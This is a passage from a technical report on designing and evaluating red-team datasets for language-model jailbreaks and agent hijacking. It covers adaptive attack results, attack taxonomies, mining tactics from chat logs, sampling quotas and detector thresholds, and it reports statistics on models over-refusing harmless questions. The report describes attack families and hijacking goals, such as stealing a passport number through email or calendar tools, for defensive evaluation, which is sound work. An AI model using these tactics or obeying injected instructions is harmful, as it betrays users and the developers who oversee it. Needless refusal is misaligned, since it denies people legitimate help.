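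This kind of forecast also doesn't give developers an example of the failure they need to fix. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of producing realistic transcripts that contain a given rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes the model on those samples. The sampling takes longest for the rarest behaviours, where a better method would help most.

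Both forecasting methods assume that the future resembles the sample. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same prompt generator and did not study attackers who adjust to the model. Feng, Liu and colleagues warn that their fitted curve may change if the mix of requests does. These methods are useful to a developer about to release a model widely because they can estimate what happens when the same kinds of attack arrive a hundred times as often, but they cannot predict new tactics.

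### Estimating the share of unseen tactics

A developer can estimate how often new tactics will turn up, as long as attackers keep behaving as they have. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to work by Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Biologists use estimates of the same quantity to judge how many more genomes they need to sequence. If *N* is the number of attacks in a random sample and *N₁* is the number whose tactic appears only once, then

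$$\text{share of future attacks with an unseen tactic} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Suppose a team labels the main tactic in each of 1,000 attacks and finds 60 whose tactic occurs nowhere else in the sample. Then about 60/1,000, or 6%, of further attacks should use a tactic the team has not seen, and the sample's coverage is about 94%. This works because, if each attack is compared with the other 999, only those 60 use a tactic missing from the rest, so 6% of the sample would have been new to a team that had seen all the other attacks.

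The estimate depends heavily on how finely the attacks are labeled. With the seven attack families from the contest in Rome, probably no family would appear exactly once in a sample of 1,000, so the estimate would be zero. With the thousands of tactic clusters that Jiang and colleagues found in chat logs, it could be much higher. Copies also distort the estimate, because if one user sends the same new attack twice, its tactic no longer counts as seen only once. The team should therefore count each user's repeats once.

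The Good-Turing estimate can also be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies it to facts in training data, restates a bound on its error that holds for any fixed distribution. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 attacks, and lowering it to 2 points would take about 64,000. The actual error is usually smaller than this worst-case bound. Even so, *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can keep the error small relative to the true share for every possible distribution. Good-Turing does well on distributions with many rare types, as attack tactics may have, but badly on some where frequency falls off quickly from common types to rare ones.

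None of this helps when attackers change tactics on purpose. The estimate treats past and future attacks as independent draws from one distribution, but attackers who are refused have a reason to abandon tactics the defender already knows. If 10% of future attacks come from people who always switch to an unseen tactic, and the rest behave as before, the unseen share rises from 6% to 0.9 × 6% + 10%, or 15.4%. A larger original sample would not reduce the 10% that comes from people who switch. The estimate also doesn't measure how well the new tactics work.

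### Attacks built against the defence

An adaptive test lets the attacker see how the defended system responds and revise the attack. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises how researchers have defeated many published defences this way. Tests by governments and developers, who have less reason to want a defence to fail, also show large differences between fixed and adaptive attacks. Most of these tests concern agent hijacking, so their percentages should not be applied directly to jailbreaks.

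*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the strongest attack in an existing benchmark succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the benchmark's tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three environments that the team had not used to develop them. The model had not changed, so the 11% reflected how old the attacks were.

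CAISI also tried each attack 25 times on five hijacking tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had the same 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked, so some attacks must have failed on nearly every try. The average doesn't show this variation, or that the tasks differed in severity, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

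Google DeepMind had a similar experience after training Gemini 2.5 to resist hijacking. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tested Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They then ran three automated attack methods directly against Gemini 2.5, trying to steal a passport number from a user's conversation.

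| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (rewrites in ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (rewrites in ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training helped against every method, but TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had used only the fixed set. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP's success rate fell much more on email.

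The contrast between 18% and 94.6% overstates the effect of adaptation, because the first figure is an average over many attacks and the second is the result for the best one. The team's earlier tests of eight added defences on Gemini 2.0 allow a fairer comparison, because they used the best attack each time. Adapting the attack to the defence gave an equal or higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight it did worse, perhaps because the defence made it harder to identify helpful changes during the search. A tester who runs only adaptive attacks can therefore miss a weakness that an old attack would have exposed.

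In later results, the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies in size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, while on Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 11.5 points. To save money, the team ran the adaptive attacks on 40 vulnerable cases. If the fixed attacks ran on every case, the choice of cases accounts for part of the gap.

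Some defences have withstood repeated attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary software that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is much easier than recognising harmful advice in all its forms, so a filter against jailbreaks may not do as well. The result also comes from a single automated attacker, and a different one might get past the filter.

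### Choosing the test for the claim

Fixed test sets are better than adaptive tests for comparing versions of a system. If a developer sends the same prompts to the old and new models with the same settings and judge, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 3% points to a change in the model, provided the sample is large enough to rule out chance. In an adaptive test, the same rise could mean that the attackers had more time or skill.

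Fixed sets drawn from recent traffic also work well for testing against the blunt and copied attacks that make up most recorded misuse. An adaptive test would exaggerate how often these attacks succeed. In the hijacking competition, participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the competition's success rates as real-world attack frequencies.

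Fixed test sets become less useful for comparing good systems. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that frontier models have saturated the fixed benchmarks for agent hijacking since autumn 2025, and that recent models have come close to saturating the competition's attacks as well. A set that every current model passes can still catch a regression, but it is little help in judging which model a determined attacker would find harder to break.

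Successful attacks saved from an adaptive test become another fixed set, and its value depends on which model they first worked on. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. A set of attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

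A claim about determined attackers needs an adaptive test, and readers need to know what the attackers could see, how many tries they had and what they knew about the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such a test for defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the defence's rules, and the tester measures how much useful work the defended agent can still do. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a fixed benchmark for detectors, limits its claim to an attacker who draws from a set list of strategies, gets no feedback and does not adapt.

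## Choosing and writing the attack prompts

An attack set supports claims only about the systems and attackers its designers had in mind, so a team should settle both before it collects any prompts. The work then goes in this order:

1. State which system the set is for, what the attacker can do and which harms matter.
2. Draw up a grid with harms down the side and attack families along the top.
3. Choose a source of prompts for each cell.
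4. Set a quota for each cell.
5. Collect or write the prompts.
6. Remove near-duplicates.
7. Record each prompt's origin, date, language and target model.

The harms depend on the system. Fraudsters may attack both a bank's support assistant and a coding agent, but only the agent can run a malicious program. The description of the attacker should include how many tries they get, whether they can open new accounts and whether they see the model's refusals.

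If the team leaves out a harm, it should give a reason. MLCommons tests eleven of its twelve harm categories for jailbreaks, leaving out specialised advice. Maple and colleagues explain in the v1.0 paper that the MLCommons rules allow detailed medical or legal answers that carry a disclaimer, and that someone who uses a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

### Drawing up the grid

The main choice is how finely to divide the harms and the attack families. Eleven harms and seventeen tactics make 187 cells, so 1,000 prompts would put about five in each. If none of the five succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With only 1,000 prompts, it is better to set quotas for 20 to 30 broad cells and use finer labels to vary the prompts within each one.

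A long list of attack types helps a team check what the broad cells leave out. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, drew on 932 security studies to compile 507 types, which they arranged in a matrix of four targets by six techniques to check how much of the threat existing benchmarks cover. The studies contained examples of 401 types. The other 106 came from threat modelling, which means working out from a system's design how someone could attack it. A team that only collects existing prompts would miss those 106. Teams could reasonably give them small quotas until someone shows that they work.

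### The MLCommons taxonomy

Version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak project supplies a ready-made set of attack categories that can serve as columns. It is a taxonomy and a method for using it, and MLCommons (2026) states that it is not a benchmark release. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into four families by how the attacker manipulates the prompt, with two categories in each family.

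| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Spelling or wording, while keeping the meaning | Hand edits to one prompt; reusable edits found by automated search or mass rewriting |
| Encoding abuse | How the text is represented | Unusual characters and encodings; structured formats wrapped around the request |
| Overt carriers | The open instructions around the request | Direct commands to ignore the rules; role-play and templates |
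| Composition and ordering | How the parts of the prompt fit together | Innocent-looking context; fragments for the model to reassemble |

The eight categories divide further into seventeen mechanisms, roughly what this report calls tactics. Hand edits, for example, include changing individual characters and rewording phrases.

Annotators must assign each attack to only its dominant mechanism. This makes counting simple, because the shares add up to 100%, and makes annotators more likely to agree. But the taxonomy leaves out prompts that combine several techniques with no clear dominant one. That is a serious omission for a dataset meant to represent real attacks, since the user-written jailbreaks that Jiang and colleagues mined from chat logs contained about six tactics each. A team can keep the benefits of the rule by giving each prompt one main label, which counts towards a quota, and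 a separate list of all its tactics.

The taxonomy also gives each mechanism a prevalence figure. According to Maple and colleagues in the v1.0 paper, it shows how well represented the mechanism is in the evidence used to build the taxonomy. That evidence came mainly from academic databases, public code repositories and online lists of attacks. An optimised suffix studied in dozens of papers could therefore score far higher than a template that thousands of people have pasted into a chatbot. The v0.7 team also added examples in later rounds to fill gaps, so the figures may partly reflect its own choices. The figures are no substitute for traffic shares when setting quotas or weighting results.

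Version 0.7 covers only single prompts. It excludes attacks that develop over a conversation, multilingual attacks, and instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs. A team that copied its columns without adding any would have no prompts of these kinds.

### Mining tactics from chat logs

Chat logs contain the attacks users try, but finding them means searching millions of ordinary conversations. Jiang and colleagues automated the search with a pipeline called WildTeaming, which they used to build the WildJailbreak training data.

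The researchers began with single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. To remove plain requests, they sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept those whose responses a classifier judged harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts.

Each filter discards some jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's tool caught only about one in ten of the jailbreaks in their ToxicChat sample. If it did no better here, it removed most of the jailbreaks before the mining began. Those it kept probably lean towards sexual content, which made up most of what it flagged in both logs. The second filter removes jailbreaks that failed against one particular model, even if they would have worked on another. A team can estimate these losses by having people read a random sample of the rejected conversations.

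Next, the researchers read about 200 prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then extracted the plain request from every prompt and listed the tactics used, including any not among the 35. It also quoted the passage where each tactic appeared and gave a reason, so that people could check its work. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics. A model told to look for new tactics may find too many, for instance by giving one tactic two names, so the average of six per prompt could be too high. Having two people independently label the same few hundred prompts would show how reliable that average is.

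Clustering then reduced the instances to 5,688 groups, averaging about 19 instances each. The number of groups depends on how similar two descriptions must be to count as the same tactic. If the threshold is loose, pretending to be a doctor and pretending to be a machine without rules might both count as role-play, and a team could fill the role-play quota with doctors alone. A strict threshold could give each trivial variant of one tactic its own quota.

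To write new attacks, WildTeaming gives a language model a plain harmful request and a random selection of tactics, and asks it to rewrite the request using them. Random selection produces combinations that users may never try, so taking some combinations directly from the logs would help. Every attack can also reflect the writing style of the model that wrote it, and using several models and some human writers would help with this.

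Finally, two automatic filters discard attacks that have drifted from the original request or are no longer harmful. The second filter could easily discard the best attacks, because a successful disguise makes a harmful request look harmless. People should therefore read a sample of the rejected prompts as well as the accepted ones. WildJailbreak ended up with about 83,000 jailbreaks among its 262,000 examples.

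### Logs, people and models as sources

No single source suits every cell. The table gives the usual strengths and weaknesses of the four main ones.

| Source | Realism | Diversity | Cost | What people have to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged prompts | High, for that service and period | Wide, with many copies | Low per prompt, plus privacy checks | Raw abuse, much of it sexual |
| Expert writers | Good for determined attackers | Limited by the small number of writers | High | Harmful answers as well as prompts |
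| Crowd workers | Better for blunt misuse than for skilled attacks | Many people, often few tactics | Moderate | A wide range of harmful material |
| Language models | Uncertain until compared with logs | Many variants, often in one style | Very low | Only the samples they check |

Jiang and colleagues counted tactics in prompts from several of these sources. The 8,981 prompts selected from WildChat contained 3,903 clusters of tactics, while 400 prompts from PAIR, an automated attack, contained 162. This comparison is unfair because a larger sample will contain more clusters even if the two sources are equally varied.

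The published totals allow a rough correction. Any cluster in the WildChat prompts has at least a 400 in 8,981 chance of appearing in a random sample of 400, so such a sample would contain at least 174 clusters on average. The true average is probably much higher, because common clusters occur in many prompts. The same method gives at least 306 clusters per 400 prompts for the 666 DAN-style templates that people had shared online. For LMSYS-Chat-1M the minimum is only 128, which is too low to show that those prompts were more varied than PAIR's. On balance, people trying to get past a chatbot's rules produced a wider range of tactics than PAIR's automated attack did.

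HH-RLHF, a safety dataset that Anthropic built with crowd workers, did much worse on the same count. A sample of 500 prompts contained 66 clusters, with an average of 1.8 tactics per prompt. This may be due more to the task than to the workers, who were attacking early models that often answered plain requests. Crowd workers facing a well-defended model, with instructions to try particular tactics, would probably write more varied attacks.

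Language models can write almost any number of prompts, but a large total can give a false impression of variety. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) made 114,000 prompts by applying 912 sets of tactics to 125 harmful requests. The prompts fill every cell of their grid but still cover only 125 requests. Six models voted on which of fourteen kinds of cyberattack each request belonged to, so if the result is wrong for one request, all 912 of its prompts are in the wrong row.

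A generator can also have a high success rate while repeating the same attack. Jiang and colleagues tested four automated methods on Vicuna-7B using requests from HarmBench, and each found a working attack for between 89.3% and 94.3% of the requests. They then tested how often each method found one, two, three, four and five distinct working attacks among 30 candidates, and averaged the five rates. They left out GCG because it needed too much compute to run that many times. WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%, but AutoDAN scored only 19.4% because it never found a second distinct attack. The model is old, but a quota for attack prompts should still count only distinct attacks.

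Human attackers are slow by comparison. The students in the Rome contest produced about 14 conversations per person-hour, and only about two of those contained a successful attack. The researchers then had to label them all. This is practical for a test of a few hundred attacks but not for a training set of 100,000.

The harm to annotators depends mostly on what they read. A team can reduce it by letting people opt out of particular subjects, limiting their hours, and hiding the model's answers from anyone who only needs to label tactics. Child sexual exploitation needs separate handling. Maple and colleagues describe it as the one category whose content has no lawful purpose, and they consulted child-safety experts on how to report results for it. A team without legal advice and specialist support should not write or collect such prompts.

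### Conversations, languages and tools

There is strong evidence that multi-turn attacks deserve their own quota. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, reports that people attacking over several turns succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests. Automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates below 10% against the same defences. Scale Labs published the successful multi-turn attacks as a dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts.

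This comparison changes two things at once, since people wrote the successful attacks and spread them over several turns. People might have done nearly as well with single prompts, or programs might have if given several turns. Testing all four combinations against the same defence, with the same number of attempts, would show how much each factor matters.

*One-Shot is Enough*, a later paper, makes part of that test easier. Ha, Kim and colleagues note that human multi-turn attacks take considerable effort and time, and present methods for rewriting them as single prompts. Running both versions against the same model keeps the request and most of the attacker's argument constant, so a difference in success would come mainly from the format.

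Security companies have also begun to report single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates separately. Cisco, which sells AI security products, contrasts a single-turn rate of 2.74% with a multi-turn rate of 24.68% to argue that buyers need both.

A saved conversation is a poor test of a different model because the attacker wrote each follow-up message in response to the first model's answers. If the new model refuses at the second turn, the third message may make no sense. Replaying the conversation is still an easy way to check for old weaknesses. For a fairer test, the team can save the attacker's goal and general approach, then have a person or an attack model carry on the conversation.

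Someone may translate a request into Zulu to avoid a filter, but an Italian who asks in Italian is simply using their own language, so the two cases need separate labels. For the languages its users speak, a team should commission prompts from native speakers, because prompts translated from English keep English phrasing and may leave out local kinds of fraud. The Rome contest shows that this is practical, since most of its conversations were in Italian.

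To test an agent, the team has to write the prompt, specify the agent's starting files, tools and permissions, and decide what counts as success. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for web agents, which separates attacks that only divert the agent from those that complete the attacker's goal. An agent that starts to send a stolen file but fails to attach it would count only as diverted. Attacks by the user and instructions hidden in web pages or emails should have separate quotas, because different people control the text.

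### A plan for 1,000 prompts

Suppose a team wants to test a general chatbot with 1,000 attacks, counting each multi-turn conversation as one. It chooses five harms and five attack families, which makes 25 cells, and sets a minimum of 24 attacks per cell, which uses 600 of the 1,000. The team gives most of the other 400 to weapons, where a successful attack could do the most damage, and to the fraud and hacking cells for the attack families it expects skilled attackers to use.

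| Harm | Plain request | Role-play | False pretext | Encoding | Multi-turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 | 40 | 60 | 24 | 40 | 204 |
| Hacking | 40 | 40 | 60 | 24 | 60 | 224 |
| Weapons | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Sexual content | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 152 |
| Harassment | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 120 |
| **Total** | 204 | 204 | 228 | 156 | 208 | **1,000** |

The minimum matches the 24 requests that MLCommons uses for each harm, and it is enough to find a serious weakness but not to rule one out. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that 24 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

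$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 0.117$$

A cell with no successes in 24 attempts is therefore consistent with a true success rate as high as about 12%. With 60 attempts, that limit falls to about 5%, and it takes 299 attempts to bring it below 1%.

These limits assume that the prompts are independent. If the 24 prompts are six requests in four similar versions each, and the versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the team has only six independent results. Zero successes in six would be consistent with a success rate as high as 39%.

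Now suppose the team runs all 1,000 attacks, and assume for simplicity that the success rate depends on the attack family but not on the harm. Without that assumption, the team would repeat the calculation for all 25 cells. The traffic shares in this invented example are the team's best estimates from its own logs.

| Attack family | Attacks | Successes | Success rate | Share of traffic | Adds to the estimate (points) |
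|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 204 | 2 | 1.0% | 75% | 0.74 |
| Role-play | 204 | 20 | 9.8% | 15% | 1.47 |
| False pretext | 228 | 34 | 14.9% | 7% | 1.04 |
| Encoding | 156 | 3 | 1.9% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Multi-turn | 208 | 62 | 29.8% | 2% | 0.60 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **121** | **12.1%** | **100%** | **3.9** |

The raw success rate of 12.1% reflects the team's quotas. Reweighted to traffic, the estimate is 3.9%. If family *i* has traffic share *wᵢ*, observed success rate *pᵢ* and *nᵢ* attacks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

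$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

which is about 1.2 points here. Plain requests account for two thirds of the variance (the sum under the square root), even though only two of them succeeded, because they make up so much of the traffic. Adding 200 more plain requests would cut the margin to about 1.0 point, while adding 200 multi-turn attacks would barely change it. But the multi-turn attacks would tell the team far more about its worst weakness, so it has to decide which question the extra money should answer.

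The margin does not include uncertainty about the traffic shares, which can affect the estimate more. If multi-turn attacks were 10% of traffic and plain requests 67%, the estimate would rise from 3.9% to 6.2%. The team should publish the estimate for several plausible traffic mixes.

Reweighting also cannot account for types of attack that have no prompts in the dataset. If the five families covered only 95% of attacks, the overall success rate could be anywhere from about 3.7%, if none of the other attacks worked, to 8.7%, if all of them did. Sampling error would widen this range.

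### Duplicates and records

A single similarity score may miss one of the two ways jailbreaks can duplicate each other. Two prompts that use the same long template for different requests look almost identical, while two prompts that disguise the same request differently may have hardly a word in common. It is better to make two comparisons, one of the plain requests and one of the text around them. WildTeaming makes this possible by using GPT-4 to extract the plain request. When the team removes copies that came from real users, it should record how many there were, because that number is evidence of how common the attack is.

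The record of a prompt's origin should include the datasets and models behind it. Hossain and colleagues took their sets of tactics from WildJailbreak, which took its tactics from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The tactics in all four therefore come from the same two logs from 2023 and 2024, though a team that combined them might think it had four independent sources. Recording dates also helps a team notice when most of its prompts are several years old.

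After running the MLCommons tests, Maple and colleagues discovered a different problem with overlap. One attack had used a Qwen model to generate its prompts, and the same model was among the eight they were testing. This may have made the model look weaker than it was. They plan to check future candidates against a list of every model used to generate or judge attacks.

The record of which model an attack worked on should include the model's settings as well as its name. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%, with the same prompts and test software.

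### Training sets and test sets

For training, a team can use far more prompts and check each one less carefully. Several disguised versions of the same request are useful because they show the model that the request stays harmful when its wording changes. The training set can also depart from real traffic by including extra examples of the attack families the defence handles worst. Cheap model-generated prompts suit this purpose, as long as the team also includes benign prompts to keep the model from refusing everything.

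In a test set, repeated requests make the results look more precise than they are, and labelling errors matter more. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a test are harmless questions that annotators have marked as harmful. A model that answers them properly and refuses everything else will get an attack success rate of 1%. If two good models differ by less than that, the errors could determine which one looks safer.

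How a team selects its test prompts also limits what the results mean. For v1.0, Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 requests on twelve models. They kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, ranked them by how many models answered safely, and took the top 75 for each harm. Two reviewers then picked 24 of these, favouring short, clear requests that would be easy to rework.

This is a good way to find requests that most models refuse when asked plainly, so that a jailbreak has a refusal to overcome. The team also chose, for each attack, the settings that worked best on three models. Both choices make the benchmark better at exposing weaknesses, but neither produces a random sample of harmful requests or of attacks. Reweighting the results to a traffic estimate would not remove this selection bias, so a developer who wants to know how often attacks succeed in practice also needs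 to fill some cells at random from its own logs.

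## Choosing benign prompts and setting thresholds

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on those 1,000 attacks, and a detector that flagged every prompt would catch them all. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model as perfectly harmless but completely useless. A red-team dataset therefore also needs benign prompts to measure a detector's false-positive rate and a model's over-refusal, which is its tendency to refuse harmless requests.

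Benign prompts also show whether a defence has learned to recognise harm or only the appearance of an attack, as they did for the model that Jiang and colleagues trained on jailbreaks alone.

### Kinds of benign prompts

Most of the benign set should be ordinary traffic, because the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic determines how many users a defence will disturb. But most ordinary prompts are easy to tell from attacks, so the team also needs benign prompts that are harder to distinguish from them.

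One hard kind of benign prompt is a harmless question that concerns a sensitive subject or uses words that sound dangerous. XSTest has 250 of these, written by hand in ten types. The types include words with a second, violent meaning (killing a Python process), violence inside a video game, definitions of crimes, and questions about historical atrocities. Another 200 prompts are unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as replacing the process with a person. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe ones.

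In 2023, Llama-2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about games, sports and similar safe settings. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after an early version of their paper and other criticism. Without the prompt, full refusals fell to 14%.

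Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the test. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gives results for a model trained to reply to harmful requests with a fixed refusal. It refused 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones. The low refusal rate on safe prompts is not enough to judge the model by, since it also answered about a quarter of the prompts it should have refused. The researchers had GPT-4o classify the responses, because a model can refuse by politely redirecting the user, without using any stock phrase. A team also has to decide whether to count partial refusals as refusals. Counting them raises Llama-2's over-refusal rate from 38% to almost 60%.

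OR-Bench is another over-refusal benchmark, which Tehabsim and colleagues use as a source of difficult benign prompts. XSTest's questions are single English sentences with no jailbreak tactic, so they cannot show whether a defence refuses role-play or false pretexts regardless of what the prompt requests. Testing this requires harmless requests written in jailbreak style, like the lookalikes in WildJailbreak.

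Jiang and colleagues trained one model on harmful prompts alone and another on the full mix. The first refused more than half of the lookalikes, while the second refused almost none. Yet on XSTest's safe questions, they refused 10.0% and 8.8%, a difference of three questions out of 250. A team that tested over-refusal only with XSTest would have missed the first model's problem with lookalikes.

To make the lookalikes, Jiang and colleagues applied jailbreak tactics to harmless requests. One example uses an invented code to ask why left-handed people face discrimination at work. WildJailbreak has 78,706 of these training prompts, almost as many as its jailbreaks. Other teams can do the same with every tactic in their attack set. Ideally, the same writers or models would produce both versions. If different models write the attacks and the benign prompts, a detector can separate them by writing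 style.

### Setting the threshold

Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, a team runs the detector on a calibration set of benign prompts and chooses the false-positive rate it will accept. If *C* is the calibration set, *s(x)* is the score of prompt *x* and *α* is the target rate, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

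where *Q* is a quantile. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a target of 5%, this is the score that only the top 50 prompts exceed.

A low false-positive target needs a large calibration set. With 200 prompts and a 1% target, only two prompts score above the threshold. Even if future traffic is exactly like the calibration set, the true false-positive rate could easily be from 0.3% to 3.6%. With 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.8%.

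Calibration prompts taken from real traffic may include attacks. Suppose 1.75% of them are jailbreaks, the share that Lin and colleagues found in ToxicChat, and that these get the highest scores. A threshold set to flag the top 1% would then miss about 43% of those jailbreaks. Using the detector itself to clean the set makes the threshold too low, because it removes difficult benign prompts along with the attacks. Human reviewers should therefore check the highest-scoring prompts before the team sets the threshold.

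### Thresholds that fail on real users

A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only if later benign traffic resembles the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with five detectors on four models. They set thresholds for 5% false positives using 200 prompts from Dolly, a public collection of curated instructions, then ran the detectors on benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat.

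The table shows the ToxicChat results for MTK, the detector that compares each prompt with stored examples, and for a linear probe trained on the same examples. The last two columns give the probe's average detection rate across twelve attack families, first with the Dolly threshold and then with a threshold set on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts.

| Model | MTK: false positives, Dolly threshold | Probe: false positives, Dolly threshold | Probe: detection, Dolly threshold | Probe: detection, ToxicChat threshold |
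|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of real users' harmless prompts, up to five times the target. The probe's detection rates at the Dolly threshold were also inflated, because they depended on flagging at least one harmless prompt in nine. At the ToxicChat threshold, its detection rates were 20 to 36 percentage points lower.

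With thresholds set on Dolly, the false positive rate on WildChat exceeded the 5% target in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Chance can explain some of the excess, since only 200 prompts were used for calibration, but Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that it would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and most of the rates were higher. MTK gave fewer false positives when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat than on Dolly, so the main problem was the kind of prompt, not the small number.

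Dolly prompts generally got lower scores than real users' prompts, so thresholds set on Dolly were too low. Part of the reason may be that the benign examples behind MTK and the probe included 300 Dolly prompts, which would lower their scores on other Dolly prompts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because two detectors that used no Dolly examples also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat for all four models. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though imperfectly. If a developer has no traffic of its own, logs from another chatbot are a better starting point than curated instructions.

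### Why 5% is too high

Even a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can be impractical when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, and its detector catches 60% of attacks. The detector would flag 600 attacks and 49,950 benign prompts, so only about 1.2% of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

| | Prompts | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
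| Attacks | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Benign prompts | 999,000 | 5% | 49,950 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | | **50,550** |

Only one in 84 flagged requests is a real attack. If the service blocks everything the detector flags, it turns away 49,950 harmless requests to stop 600 attacks. Having people review the flagged requests instead, at a minute each, would take about 840 hours.

In general, if attacks make up a share *π* of traffic, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the share of flags that are real attacks is

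$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase this share only from 1.2% to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would increase it to about 55%, because the detector would raise only about 500 false alarms. When attacks are this rare, reducing false positives helps much more than catching more attacks, provided the detection rate does not fall sharply.

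### What AUROC hides

In experiments by Tehabsim and colleagues, detection rates fell a long way at stricter thresholds. When they used real users' prompts to set thresholds for 1% false positives, no detector that used a model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve attack families on any of the four models.

The usual summary measure for detectors, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), showed little sign of this. AUROC is the chance that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign prompt, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cliff's delta, the statistic Creo and colleagues used to compare conversations, equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the two carry the same information.

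The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the average detection rate across false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1%, where a deployed detector may have to operate, get only a hundredth of the weight in that average.

If every attack scores higher than 95% of benign prompts but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is high, at 0.95, but the detector catches no attacks at any false-positive rate below 5%. MTK came close to this on Llama-2 with SAA, the attack that combines a template with an optimised suffix. Its AUROC was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them.

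AUROC can also put detectors in the wrong order. The table gives averages across the twelve families on Llama-3.

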